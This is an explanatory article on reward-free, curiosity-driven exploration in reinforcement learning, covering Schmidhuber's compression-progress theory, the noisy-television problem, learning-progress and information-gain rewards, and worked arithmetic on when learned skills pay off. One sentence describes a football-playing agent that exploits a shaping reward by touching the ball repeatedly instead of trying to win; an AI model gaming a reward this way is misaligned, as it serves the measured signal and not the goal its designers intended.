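# How reward-free exploration of learnable regularities can speed up goal-directed learning

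## What is exploration without reward, and what counts as a regularity?

In reward-free exploration, a learning agent (such as a program, a robot or a young animal) tries things out in its surroundings with no task to complete and no score for success. Research on it belongs mainly to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error, and draws on an older psychology of play and curiosity. The subject is interesting because an agent that uses idle time to find out how its surroundings respond may gain knowledge and behaviours that help it reach a later goal faster, even one that nobody had in mind at the time.

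The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has argued for a version of this claim since 1990. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, begins with a baby that is neither hungry nor thirsty but still moves its eyes, fingers and tongue and observes what happens. Once it can predict these effects, it can more easily plan how to escape hunger or heat. According to Schmidhuber, the baby quickly tires of things it understands well and things it does not understand at all, and keeps looking for effects that it cannot yet explain but could easily learn.

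### Reinforcement learning when reward is rare

In reinforcement learning an agent deals with its environment in a series of time steps. At each step it observes a state (the position on a game board, say, or a robot's camera image), chooses an action, and receives a number, the reward. The rule by which it picks an action in each state is its policy. Learning consists in changing the policy so that the agent can expect more reward in total, usually with later rewards counting for less:

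G = r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) traces the simplest algorithms of this kind to the psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1911 "Law of Effect", the principle that the tendency to produce an action grows stronger when a satisfactory state of affairs follows it. External reward is the signal that scores success at a task set from outside the agent, such as 1 for winning at backgammon and 0 for losing.

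In many tasks, that signal is almost always zero. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) uses the usual term for this, sparse reward, meaning that the agent gets feedback only when it reaches a goal it does not yet know about, which rarely happens. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Barto and Chentanez, gives an example in a simulated playroom, where a toy monkey cries out only if the room is dark, music is playing and a bell rings, all at once. The agent has to turn on the light to tell the block that starts the music from another that looks equally grey in the dark, find and press the block, turn the light off again, and kick a ball into the bell. Counting the movements of eye, hand and marker in between, this takes 14 steps, and only the cry earns external reward. The agent always has at least nine actions to choose from, so random choice would produce any particular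 sequence of 14 less than once in 20 trillion attempts. The chance of making the monkey cry out is higher, because many sequences work and the music stays on while the agent acts at random, but it is still low.

Why learning stalls in such a room is a matter of simple arithmetic. One standard method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of the future reward that follows each action in each state. After every step it moves the estimate for the action just taken towards

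r + γ · (the best estimate available in the next state).

If all the estimates start at zero and every reward so far has been zero, this target is also zero. The estimates therefore don't change, and the agent's thousandth attempt is no better directed than its first. The usual fix is to take a random action every so often, but this only helps if random actions reach the goal. Designers can also add hints, a method called reward shaping, but this requires someone who knows the task, and the hints can teach the wrong behavior. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent earns extra reward for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

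### Intrinsic reward

Intrinsic reward is a signal that the agent computes from its own experience or learning, independently of any task. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, puts the condition strictly: the computation may use only what the agent observes during its lifetime, and no hidden properties of the environment. Candidates include the novelty of a state, the error of a prediction and the amount by which predictions have improved, and they behave quite differently. The common way to combine intrinsic with external reward is a weighted sum:

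r = r_ext + β·r_int

The weight β, which is zero or larger, sets how much a unit of intrinsic reward counts relative to a unit of external reward. With β = 0, the agent learns from external reward alone. Suppose that reaching a goal gives 1 point of external reward and that intrinsic reward is measured in bits of information. If β is 0.01, an agent gaining one bit per step needs a hundred steps to match the reward from one visit to the goal. If β is 1, a single bit counts as much as the goal, and the agent may have little reason to go there. According to *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), designers typically fix β in advance and tune it by hand, although the right balance may differ between tasks, stages of training and even states.

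The learning algorithm needs no change, because it receives only the number r. Schmidhuber made this point in his early papers, and Barto treats it as the common basis of all such work. Barto is less sure that the two kinds of reward can be cleanly separated in animals. Every reward signal in an animal arises inside its nervous system, including the one that follows a pat on the head. He therefore describes a continuum from behaviour that bears immediately on survival, such as eating, to behaviour whose benefit is remote and uncertain, such as play. The line seems easier to draw for artificial agents, since a designer writes the external reward for a particular task and can remove it.

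An agent that explores can learn a world model, which predicts what its actions will lead to. It can also learn skills, which are behaviours lasting several steps that it can store and reuse, such as turning on the playroom light from any starting position of the eye and hand (a common formal version is the "option"). Schmidhuber and Barto disagree about which of these curiosity is for. In Barto's account, Schmidhuber thinks the whole purpose is a better world model, whereas Barto thinks prediction is useful only because it helps with control. For example, people cannot control the weather, but a forecast lets them cancel a picnic. Barto expects Schmidhuber to reply that control grows out of behaviour aimed at improving the model, and he leaves the question open.

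### Regularity as compressibility

Schmidhuber's notion of a regularity comes from the theory of data compression. Data contain a regularity if some program much shorter than the raw data can reproduce them without loss. Video is regular in this sense because most frames closely resemble the ones before them, so a program need only store the differences. Random noise contains no regularity because no shorter program can reproduce it.

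Prediction and compression are closely linked because an observation to which a predictor gave probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to record. A thousand tosses of a fair coin take 1,000 bits. If a predictor is right about 99 in 100 yes-or-no observations, with 99 per cent confidence each time, a thousand of them take only about 81 bits. The total must also include the length of the predictor, since otherwise a predictor that merely stored the whole history would look perfect. Counting both the bits for the model and the bits for its mistakes is the principle of minimum description length.

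How much regularity an agent can find depends on the agent. A simple statistical learner cannot predict the next digit of π better than chance, yet a very short program computes all the digits. The ideal measure of regularity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data, but it cannot be computed, only approximated from above. Schmidhuber accepts that a limited predictor will therefore miss some patterns, and that an agent relying on it will stop putting effort into them.

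More recently, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) introduced "epiplexity", the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, separate from the data's random content. Simple colour gradients and highly repetitive code have little structure and little randomness. Configuration files full of randomly generated keys and file paths have plenty of random content but almost nothing to learn. By design, epiplexity does not measure whether the structure matters to any particular task, and Schmidhuber's definition doesn't either. A regularity is something an agent can learn, whether or not a later task needs it.

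### The dark room, the noisy screen and the boxes

An agent that always stays in a dark room soon predicts its unchanging input perfectly. An agent in front of a screen of white noise never predicts it at all. By the standard of classical information theory these are opposites, the noise carrying a great deal of information and the darkness almost none. Schmidhuber classes both as boring, because neither leaves anything to learn. What he wants an agent to look for is a pattern that it has not yet learned but can learn. The difference shows up if one counts the bits needed to record 1,000 black-or-white observations from each source:

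| Source | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room, already familiar | close to 0 | close to 0 | close to 0 |
| White noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar ten-step pattern, repeated 100 times | 1,000 | a few dozen | more than 900 |

The agent can tell the repeating pattern from the noise only by trying to learn them. This is why Schmidhuber rewards the agent for improvement in its model, not for the model's state at any one moment.

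His first illustration is an environment full of red and blue boxes. Each red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains a white-noise generator. At the start the agent has no reason to prefer either colour. After opening a few of each, it has improved its predictions and collected intrinsic reward only from the red ones. The part of the agent that selects actions then only has to learn the simple policy of opening the next unopened red box. An agent can therefore predict where it will learn something before it has been there, by generalising from places where it learned something before, as it would generalise about food.

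The boxes are an easy thought experiment, because a visible cue separates the learnable from the unlearnable without error, and each red box holds a new pattern, so there is something to learn for as long as there are red boxes. Most environments don't mark noise so clearly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine with an alarm that may or may not ring some day. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between a mode that reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and a mode that keeps a display of random digits and colours running. The agent knows the display's probabilities from the beginning and can learn nothing from it, yet several widely used intrinsic rewards favour the display. The display is like a blue box, and whether an agent chooses it depends on which intrinsic reward the agent has.

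Schmidhuber has also described this kind of behaviour as "exploring the predictable", where "predictable" means what the agent could learn to predict, not what it already predicts. An agent built to stay with what it already predicts would have every reason to sit in the dark. Schmidhuber makes this objection to a proposal by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, in which agents act to keep their prediction errors small. Friston's group had anticipated the complaint that such an agent should "retire to a dark room and cover my ears". In Schmidhuber's account, once the agent can predict something, the intrinsic reward from that source falls to zero and the agent does better elsewhere. Data that looked like noise on a first visit can also become compressible later, when the model has improved enough.

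### A bonus during a task, or a phase before it

"Curiosity" covers two arrangements that need separate evidence. One is the exploration bonus, an intrinsic reward that the agent receives while it is already learning a task, so that it learns from a weighted sum of intrinsic and external reward. The bonus is meant to help the agent reach the external reward sooner. It has worked if the agent reaches the goal, even if what the agent learned along the way has no further use.

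An exploration phase has no external reward and ends before the agent is given a task. In the task phase that follows, the agent relies on what it kept from exploring, such as a world model, a set of skills, and perhaps the recorded data. This is much more demanding than exploring with a known task, because what the agent keeps has to be useful for a goal that didn't guide its exploration. A fair comparison also has to specify whether the exploration steps count towards the total needed to learn the task. One advantage of separating the phases is that the designer can drop the intrinsic reward once the task begins. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a bonus that never fades may push the final policy away from the best one for the task.

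Published experiments do not always separate an exploration phase without external reward from an intrinsic bonus added to external reward. In the toy-monkey task of Singh and colleagues, external reward was available from the first step, both to the agent with intrinsic reward and to the agent without it. This makes the experiment a test of a bonus, although the agent with intrinsic reward also learned skills it could have used in other tasks. Results from bonuses give only indirect evidence that an exploration phase can prepare an agent for goals that have not yet been set.

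### Where the idea came from

Psychological theories of exploration came before computational ones. Jean Piaget described children as fitting new experience into the schemas they already have (assimilation) and changing the schemas when it doesn't fit (accommodation). Schmidhuber reads these as informal versions of compressing data and improving the compressor. From the 1950s, Daniel Berlyne argued that novelty and surprise themselves motivate exploration, and that moderate novelty is the most attractive. Neither theory was detailed enough to build an agent from. Schmidhuber's first system, in 1990, had one neural network that predicted sensory input and another that chose actions, and it rewarded the second in proportion to the first's errors. Because this could draw an agent to noise, his 1991 systems rewarded improvement in the predictions instead. Belikov credits him with the first formal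 computational methods in the field, but Barto also lists Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM, which searched using built-in rules for what is interesting, and an "exploration bonus" that Richard Sutton proposed in 1991. The term "intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning" comes from papers that Barto, Singh and Chentanez published in 2004 and 2005. They drew on the psychologist Robert White, who argued in 1959 that animals gain a general competence through play and exploration. They wanted artificial agents to build up reusable skills in the same way.

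## Why should exploring regularities help with goals set later?

A child at play, or an agent in an exploration phase, spends time and energy on things that earn it nothing at the moment. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, gives a brief reason why this may be worthwhile. A short explanation of past experience usually captures something that repeats, so it also helps to predict the future, and an agent that can predict the future can plan better. He concludes that every intelligent system with future goals should want to compress its history. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

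1. Tasks in the same world share that world's regularities.
2. An agent can learn these regularities without external reward.
3. It can keep what it has learned and reuse it in a task.
4. Reuse shortens the search for external reward.
5. So exploring early can repay its cost.

All four premises are at least partly empirical. In a model, tasks can share regularities by definition. In *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (2015), for example, all tasks share the states and actions of a single base problem, and each new task adds only start and goal states. The agent has to minimise the average time it takes to solve new tasks. A house is roughly like this, since its doors open the same way whether the task is to fetch a cup or to close a window. Whether real tasks share this much is an empirical question. Schmidhuber is optimistic and notes that gravity works the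 same way on Jupiter and Mars, and that mountains usually don't move overnight. But when a robot moves from a kitchen to a warehouse, little of what it learned may still apply except how its own arm works.

The least controversial premise is that an agent can learn without external reward, because it can check its predictions against what it observes. How much it can learn this way is less certain. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that in an arbitrary world, an agent that tries one action in one state learns nothing about the combinations it hasn't tried. The agent can learn faster than by trying every combination only if some structure connects different states and actions.

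In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, Pappalardo (2026) had agents in a family of small grid worlds practise on goals they set themselves, at the edge of their abilities. These agents later explored and adapted better than agents that started from scratch, including on new objectives, new maps and changed rules. They also did better than agents prepared with DIAYN, another reward-free method, which trains agents to develop skills that are easy to tell apart, so what an agent practises without reward also matters.

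Meinert and colleagues find the evidence for reuse strongest when a reward-free phase comes before an announced task phase. They have found no demonstration of a single agent that keeps learning this way throughout its life and uses what it has learned when a new goal comes up unannounced. They also stress that a test needs a comparison agent that differs only in lacking the earlier experience. Without one, fast progress after the reward appears may only mean that the agent is good at learning from reward.

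The premise that reuse shortens the search also depends on the assumption that what an agent finds easy to learn is what its later tasks require.

### Where the gain comes from

Exploration can help an agent find the external reward. Until it does, a method like Q-learning has no reward to learn from. A walker that picks left or right at random on every step is typically about 10 steps from its starting point after 100 steps. If it keeps to each choice for ten steps, it is typically about 32 steps away, so it is more likely to find something new. *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) lists this among the claimed benefits of skills, along with the idea that random choices are more useful when they are made among meaningful actions. For example, a robot that has to cross a room does better by trying random positions on the floor than by trying random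 forces in its joints. Skills can help in this way even if the final solution doesn't use them, because ordinary learning can take over once the agent has found the reward.

Searching over skills instead of single actions also helps, because the agent has fewer decisions to get right. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a language model that earned no reward on a hard path-finding problem began to solve it once the training also included easier ones. The paper suggests that the easier problems taught the model skills, such as following a branch to its end and then backtracking. It could then search among skills instead of among the far more numerous sequences of tokens, the words or parts of words it produces one at a time. Because the easier problems gave external reward, this result is evidence for reusing skills but not for learning them without reward.

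An agent can also save trials by predicting outcomes. Meinert and colleagues write that without a world model, an agent learns about a course of action only by carrying it out. Suppose that a building has 100 states, that four actions are available in each, and that each action always has the same effect in the same state. Then 400 facts are enough to work out where any sequence of actions leads, however long it is. For small worlds, there are proofs that enough reward-free data allows near-optimal planning for any reward specified later. But the agent needs to know the goal. If nobody tells it where the external reward is, a perfect map of the building only lets it check each room more quickly.

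### A search with and without skills

The gain from searching over skills is the easiest to calculate. Suppose an unfamiliar machine has four buttons and a goal requires 12 correct presses in a row. There are 4¹² = 16,777,216 possible sequences. Only one earns external reward, and partly correct sequences earn nothing. An agent that never repeats a sequence needs at most 16.8 million trials, and half that on average. The figures below are for the worst case.

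This time, the agent first explores by trying every four-press sequence once, which takes 4⁴ = 256 trials. Most sequences do nothing lasting, but ten have a clear effect, such as opening a hatch. The agent stores these ten as skills, which work from any state. If three skills in a row reach the goal, the agent has to make only three choices, each from 14 options (ten skills and four single presses), so there are 14³ = 2,744 sequences to try. Adding the 256 exploration trials gives 3,000 trials, about 5,600 times fewer than before.

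The same skills can also make the search much harder. Suppose the goal requires 12 presses and none of the ten skills forms any part of the sequence. An agent that still picks from all 14 options has to make 12 correct choices in a row, and there are 14¹², or about 5.7 × 10¹³, possible sequences of 12 choices. That is 3.4 million times as many as if it had never learned the skills. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a general trade-off in which acting through skills helps an agent with long tasks and rare rewards but makes it vulnerable to bad subgoals and badly trained skills.

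There are cases in between, where the skills cover some of the 12 presses and the agent has to find the rest one at a time:

| Skills that fit the goal | Correct choices needed | Possible sequences |
|---|---|---|
| No skills learned | 12 from 4 options | 16.8 million |
| Three | 3 from 14 options | 2,744 |
| Two | 6 from 14 options | 7.5 million |
| One | 9 from 14 options | 20.7 billion |
| None | 12 from 14 options | 57 trillion |

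One useful skill therefore makes the search larger than it would be with no skills, and two only halve it. If an agent has A actions to choose from and needs L of them to reach the goal, adding n skills shrinks the search only if (A + n)ᵏ is less than Aᴸ, where k is the number of choices the agent has to make with the skills. Here, k must be 6 or less for the skills to help.

This danger depends partly on the agent's design, however. The agent could try all combinations of up to three choices, give up on the skills if none works, and go back to single presses. Exploring and then trying the skills without success would add 3,000 trials to 16.8 million, an increase of less than 0.02 per cent. The very poor result in the last row occurs only if the agent gives its skills the same weight as single actions and never stops using them.

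The example relies on several other simplifications:

- The machine returns to the same starting state after every trial and always responds in the same way.
- Exactly one sequence works, whereas most real goals can be reached in many ways.
- A four-press trial counts as much as a twelve-press trial.
- Each skill works from any state. If the agent had to test every four-press sequence separately in 100 different states, exploring would take 25,600 trials. That would still be a bargain when three skills fit.
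- The agent recognises the ten sequences worth keeping without any external reward to guide it.

The last of these matters most. If the agent had stored all 256 sequences as skills, three choices from 256 would have given 256³ possibilities, the same number as 4¹². Longer moves alone don't reduce the number of possibilities, so all of the saving comes from keeping the right ten sequences and discarding the other 246.

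### When exploration repays its cost

Let B be the number of trials that a task takes without skills, S the number it takes to try out the skills, and C the number spent on exploration. Let K be the number of later tasks, and p the fraction of them that the skills fit. The agent tries its skills first and falls back on single actions if they fail. Each task then costs S trials, plus B more in the fraction 1 − p of cases where the skills don't fit, plus an equal share of the exploration, C/K. Exploration pays if this total is less than B, which simplifies to:

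p·B > S + C/K

For the 12-press goal, B is 16.8 million, S is 2,744 and C is 256. Even with only one task, exploration saves time on average if the skills have a better than 1 in 5,600 chance of fitting. Ten sequences picked at random would not meet this condition, because the chance that they include all three parts of an arbitrary goal is (10/256)³, or about 1 in 16,800. They would still fall short with more tasks, because even if exploration took no time, the chance would have to be better than 1 in 6,100. In this example, curiosity-driven exploration has to find skills that fit about three times as often as random ones do.

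The number of tasks matters more when goals are easy. If a goal takes only four presses, there are 256 sequences to try, as many as in the exploration phase. With skills that always fit, the agent needs at most 14 trials per task. Exploring first then takes 270 trials instead of 256 for a single task, but 284 instead of 512 for two. If the skills fit only one task in ten, it takes 23 tasks to make up for the exploration trials, and if they fit only one in twenty, exploring first never saves trials.

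In experiments with neural networks, exploration tends to take more steps than it saves on any single task, so it speeds up learning overall only if the agent goes on to learn several tasks. *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026) assumes an exploration phase of M steps and tasks that the agent must solve within N steps each, with N much smaller than M. Suppose that M is a million, and that a task takes 110,000 steps from scratch but only 10,000 after exploring. The agent then saves 100,000 steps per task and needs ten tasks to make up for the exploration phase. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) defends its own exploration phase as an overhead spread over all potential later tasks, which is reasonable only if those tasks actually arrive. *Data-efficient Hindsight Off-policy Option Learning* (2020) notes that, even when the agent has a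 task to learn from, finding skills that both solve the task and last for many steps can take more data than simply solving it.

Counting the steps spent exploring can overstate what an agent gives up, because steps are more valuable at some times than at others. A baby who is fed and warm, or a robot between jobs, loses little by exploring. Waiting to explore also has a risk. Meinert and colleagues point out that an agent that learns only what its current reward calls for may later need other knowledge and no longer have access to the experience that would have taught it.

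### When it helps to ignore the reward

So far the later goal has been unknown during exploration, but an agent may even do better to ignore a goal it already has. Oudeyer (2018) argues this in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* with the example of a baby of eight or nine months who has seen a box of sweets on top of a piece of kitchen furniture. The baby can't stand up, crawls badly and doesn't know that a chair can be anything but an obstacle. Trying harder to get the sweets won't help, because the solution involves actions the baby can't yet imagine.

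A more frequent reward for getting closer to the box would be what Oudeyer calls deceptive, because small improvements in it lead the learner away from the best solution. The baby would crawl to the foot of the furniture and stretch out an arm, but it still couldn't reach the sweets. The best solution starts with moving away from them to fetch a chair. Oudeyer advises forgetting the sweets for a few months and letting the baby play, because the problem is much easier for a child who has learned to walk, push chairs around and climb on them.

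Oudeyer supports this with a robot experiment that Forestier and colleagues reported in 2017. A ball is out of a humanoid robot's reach, but the robot can push a joystick that moves a toy crane, and the crane can push the ball. If an engineer rewarded the robot only for moving the ball, almost every random arm movement would earn zero, since most don't even touch the joystick. The robot in the experiment instead sets its own goals, such as moving its hand in a certain direction, and practises those on which it is making the most learning progress.

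The learner begins by practising with its hand, because that is where it improves fastest. While aiming for something else, it knocks the joystick and records what it did. The joystick then becomes worth practising with, which leads the learner to the crane and finally to the ball. This takes a few hours, whereas Oudeyer argues that random search for the ball reward would have taken prohibitively long.

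The argument is convincing for rewards that are rare or deceptive. An agent loses nothing by ignoring a reward that gives it no signal, and may do better by ignoring a misleading one. But when the reward reliably points towards the goal, ignoring it discards useful information. The experiment's result also depends on how the objects are connected. The easiest thing to learn about (the hand) leads to the next easiest (the joystick), and so on up to the ball. Learning progress also steers the robot away from things it cannot control, such as another robot moving about the room. If the robot could have moved the ball only by using something that offered no learning progress, the same mechanism would have steered it away from the ball too.

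### Is what is easy to learn also useful?

The claim that exploring regularities helps with later goals is the weakest part of the argument. An agent may quickly learn the intricate pattern of a carpet and never need it. The combination of a safe has no regularity to discover, yet knowing it may be very useful.

The assumption is most plausible for the effects of an agent's own actions. Almost any task set from outside requires the agent to change something, so knowing how to move a hand or open a door is likely to help with many of them. Meinert and colleagues likewise say that different objectives often have things in common, including behaviours that reliably change the state of the world and the effects of objects. The case is weaker for patterns that an agent can only watch, although some of these are also useful, as in Barto's example of a weather forecast.

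In *Merits of Curiosity* (2025), Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated agents with six different intrinsic rewards exploring 135 kinds of artificial environment, made of rooms and corridors, and measured how quickly each agent reached an external reward. In one condition, the reward was there from the start. In another, it appeared after 2,000 steps and the agent was told where, which closely resembles an exploration phase followed by a task phase. In the third, it also appeared after 2,000 steps, but unannounced.

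Agents that sought information gain did best in the first two conditions. Agents that sought novelty, meaning rarely visited states, did best when the reward appeared late and unannounced, because they kept returning to every part of the environment. Novelty was among the best guides for discovering states and building an accurate model when the states formed a straight line, but among the worst when there were many branches. So what an agent should explore depends on the environment and on how the goal will appear. An agent that combined novelty with information gain came close to the best result in all three conditions, which suggests that it does not need to know either in advance.

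This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The environments were small, the agents had perfect memory, and the task was always to reach a place, so knowing the layout was bound to be relevant. The agents never had to choose between learning the layout and learning other regularities, such as the pattern on a carpet, as an agent with limited time and memory would have to in a richer environment.

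Schmidhuber openly assumes that exploring regularities helps with later goals. In *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (2006), he takes it for granted that building a world model is good, although he adds that an ideal universal learner could find out for itself whether curiosity helps. In 2008 he made the assumption explicit, writing that in realistic worlds a better explanation of the past "can only help" with later tasks. In his 2010 overview, he concedes that one can always design an environment in which the bias towards regularities hurts performance. He reports that his own experiments showed faster collection of external reward, but they can't rule out such environments.

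In a variant of Schmidhuber's example, 50 red boxes contain learnable patterns, 50 blue boxes contain noise, and one of the hundred also contains an external reward. An agent that opens boxes in random order finds the reward after about 50 openings on average. A curious agent that has learned to prefer red opens all the red boxes first, so it needs about 25 openings on average if the reward is in a red box and about 75 if it is in a blue one. If both colours are equally likely to hold the reward, the two agents do equally well on average. Curiosity therefore helps only if rewards turn up more often among learnable things than among unlearnable ones. If the reward is in a blue box and the supply of new red boxes never runs out, as in the original example, a curious agent with no other motive will never find it.

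## Which intrinsic rewards lead an agent to what it can learn?

To seek out what it can learn, an agent needs an intrinsic reward that distinguishes patterns from noise. Such a reward is hard to design because the agent at first predicts an unfamiliar pattern and pure noise equally badly. Researchers have tried rewarding agents for making prediction errors, improving their predictions, changing their beliefs, reaching rarely visited states and having control over what happens next. These rewards can lead an agent to explore different parts of the same environment.

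### Prediction error and the noisy television

Schmidhuber's 1990 system used the simplest measure, rewarding the controller (the network that chooses actions) for the world model's error:

r_int = ‖o − ô‖²

Here o is the actual observation and ô the predicted one. The formula sums the squared differences between them, for example over all the pixels of an image. The agent needs only a model that it can train on whatever it observes. Training the model network lowers the error, while the controller network learns to raise it. *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity* (2019) places a later method for producing realistic images in the same family. In that method, the "environment" returns only 1 or 0, depending on whether the output belongs to a given set.

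Herrmann, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) note in *Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* that rewarding prediction error works well in many deterministic environments. A large error there usually means the model still has something to learn. In other environments, the error can stay large because the outcome is random or because the model is too simple to predict it.

The standard example is a television showing white noise, which can hold such an agent in front of it indefinitely. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the next observation as

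o′ = g(s′, a) + ε

where g depends on the new state and the action, and ε is noise that depends on neither. Even a model that has learned g perfectly makes an average squared error equal to the variance of ε, and the agent collects that amount as reward on every visit. The television may already be on when the agent arrives, or the agent may hold a remote control that switches it on. The remote control makes matters worse, since the agent can then produce noise wherever it happens to be.

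Some later methods still reward prediction error but change what the agent predicts. One predicts only the features of an observation that the agent's actions can influence. Another, random network distillation, has the agent predict the output of a fixed network with random weights. A third method instead trains several models and rewards disagreement between them. When the agent faces a noisy screen, the models all settle on the same average prediction, so their disagreement shrinks although their errors stay large. Hou and colleagues argue that methods for filtering out noise generally need a lot of data before they work, and that the agent meanwhile wastes much of its early exploration on the noise.

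### Learning progress in three rooms

Schmidhuber's 1991 alternative was to reward improvement:

r_int = E_old − E_new

E_old is the model's error before it learns from the latest experience, and E_new is its error afterwards. Suppose that an agent can enter a dark room, where its error is always 0, a noise room, where its error is always 1, or a pattern room, where its error starts at 1 and halves with each visit. In the dark room, both error and progress are always 0. In the noise room, progress is always 0. The other values are:

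| Visit to the room | Error, noise room | Error, pattern room | Progress, pattern room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.016 | 0.008 |

An agent rewarded for error gets 1 point for its first visit to either the noise room or the pattern room. Each later visit to the noise room also earns 1 point, but later visits to the pattern room earn 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to only 1 point in total. The agent therefore settles in the noise room, with the pattern half learned.

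An agent rewarded for progress gets no reward in the noise room and returns to the pattern room. If each visit takes 0.01 points of effort, the first six visits are worthwhile. The seventh would earn only 0.008 points, so the agent leaves with an error of about 0.016. If a new pattern room opens, the first visit there earns 0.5 points again.

Real noise fluctuates, which makes progress harder to measure. If the error in the noise room were 1.2 on one visit and 0.8 on the next, subtracting one from the other would show progress of 0.4 where there was none. One of the 1991 systems dealt with this by training a second network to predict how the model's output would change through learning, and used the size of the predicted change as the intrinsic reward. Suppose the model gives heads a probability of 0.5 and adjusts it by 0.05 after every toss of a fair coin. Heads raises the estimate to 0.55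 and tails lowers it to 0.45, so the second network learns to predict an average change of zero, and the intrinsic reward is zero.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues objected that comparing errors just before and just after a single experience is sensitive to chance, and fails for learners that memorise things immediately. Schmidhuber replied that the second network exists to average out chance, and that measuring the model on the whole history removes the problem.

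Two other difficulties seem harder to solve. The reward shrinks as the agent learns, so an agent that estimates a room's value from past visits will always overestimate it. Schmidhuber concedes that traditional reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to work well in this situation. Progress may also start late. If the error in the pattern room stayed at 1 for ten visits before it began to fall, the agent could not distinguish the room from the noise room until then, and would probably give up on it.

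### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues have turned learning progress into a method for agents that see camera images, Learning Progress Monitoring. One network predicts the next observation. A second network, the error model, looks at the current observation and action and predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is

r_int = (expected log error before the update) − (log error now)

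where the error is the mean squared difference between the predicted and actual images. The error model learns from a queue of recent errors, and the agent receives no intrinsic reward until this queue is full. In front of a noisy screen the expected and actual errors are equally large on average, so they cancel.

Hou and colleagues show that a simpler method, comparing the new predictor with a saved copy of the old one on the same observation, can give a negative result even when the agent has gained information. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that their own reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and is zero when there is no gain.

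With the logarithm, the agent in the three-room example earns the same reward each time its error halves, because the natural logarithm falls by about 0.69 whether the error drops from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.002 to 0.001. If the error in the pattern room kept halving forever, the agent would keep earning reward there. In practice, a network's error eventually stops falling, and the reward then stops.

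The first test used images of handwritten digits. A picture of a 0 was always followed by the same picture, and a picture of a 1 by a random picture of another digit. The reward from Learning Progress Monitoring fell to zero for both digits after about 150 training steps. A method that subtracts an estimate of the noise from the error took about 400 steps and temporarily favoured the random pictures. A method that rewards observations for being unlike earlier ones favoured them throughout.

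Agents without external reward explored a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable states. One version had a wall of flickering random pixels, and another showed the agent a random photograph whenever it stood still. Learning Progress Monitoring reached 1,434 states with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other method. In the maze without noise, the method that rewards dissimilarity narrowly led with 1,276. Judging from the overall average, Learning Progress Monitoring reached about 1,269 there, fewer than with the noisy wall, so the results probably vary a good deal by chance.

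A third test used a simulated car in a valley. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and returned random observations. The table shows the share of combinations of position and speed that agents visited under five of the seven methods:

| What the agent is rewarded for | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement between several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
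| Error on features it can influence | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Error in predicting a random network | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Learning progress ranked fifth of the seven methods without noise and first with it. Its lead over model disagreement is small given that its results with noise had a standard deviation of almost 15 points over only five runs. The test does show that a method can explore very well in a clean environment and fail in a noisy one. It also suggests that methods robust to noise explore less well when there is none.

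Hou and colleagues also combined the reward with external reward in Atari games, where it gave the best score in four of six tests. Adding random photographs lowered its score in *Space Invaders* by 3.9 per cent, while the method that had done best without them lost its entire score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are very sparse, it began to score within 20 million steps, while the other methods needed at least 40 million to reach comparable scores.

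### Information gain

Progress can also be measured in the agent's beliefs. A 1995 system from Schmidhuber's group rewarded the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's probabilities after an observation and those before it:

r_int = Σ p_new(w) · log₂( p_new(w) / p_old(w) )

The 1995 system compared probabilities for the next event. Many later versions compare probabilities for possible worlds w, which are different accounts of how the environment works. Suppose that a switch either controls a lamp or does nothing, and the agent thinks both equally likely. One press raises the probability of the true account from 0.5 to 1, so the agent receives a reward of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. It receives no reward for a second press or for tossing a coin it knows to be fair, because neither changes its beliefs about w.

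The largest rewards come from overturning a confident belief. An agent that was 99 per cent sure the lamp worked earns 6.6 bits if it finds that the lamp doesn't. But it gives this a 1 per cent chance, so it expects only 0.08 bits from pressing the switch. An agent that plans by its own beliefs therefore prefers experiments whose outcomes it is unsure of. Herrmann and colleagues have a separate controller choose the experiments, and it can learn from experience where the model tends to be confident and wrong.

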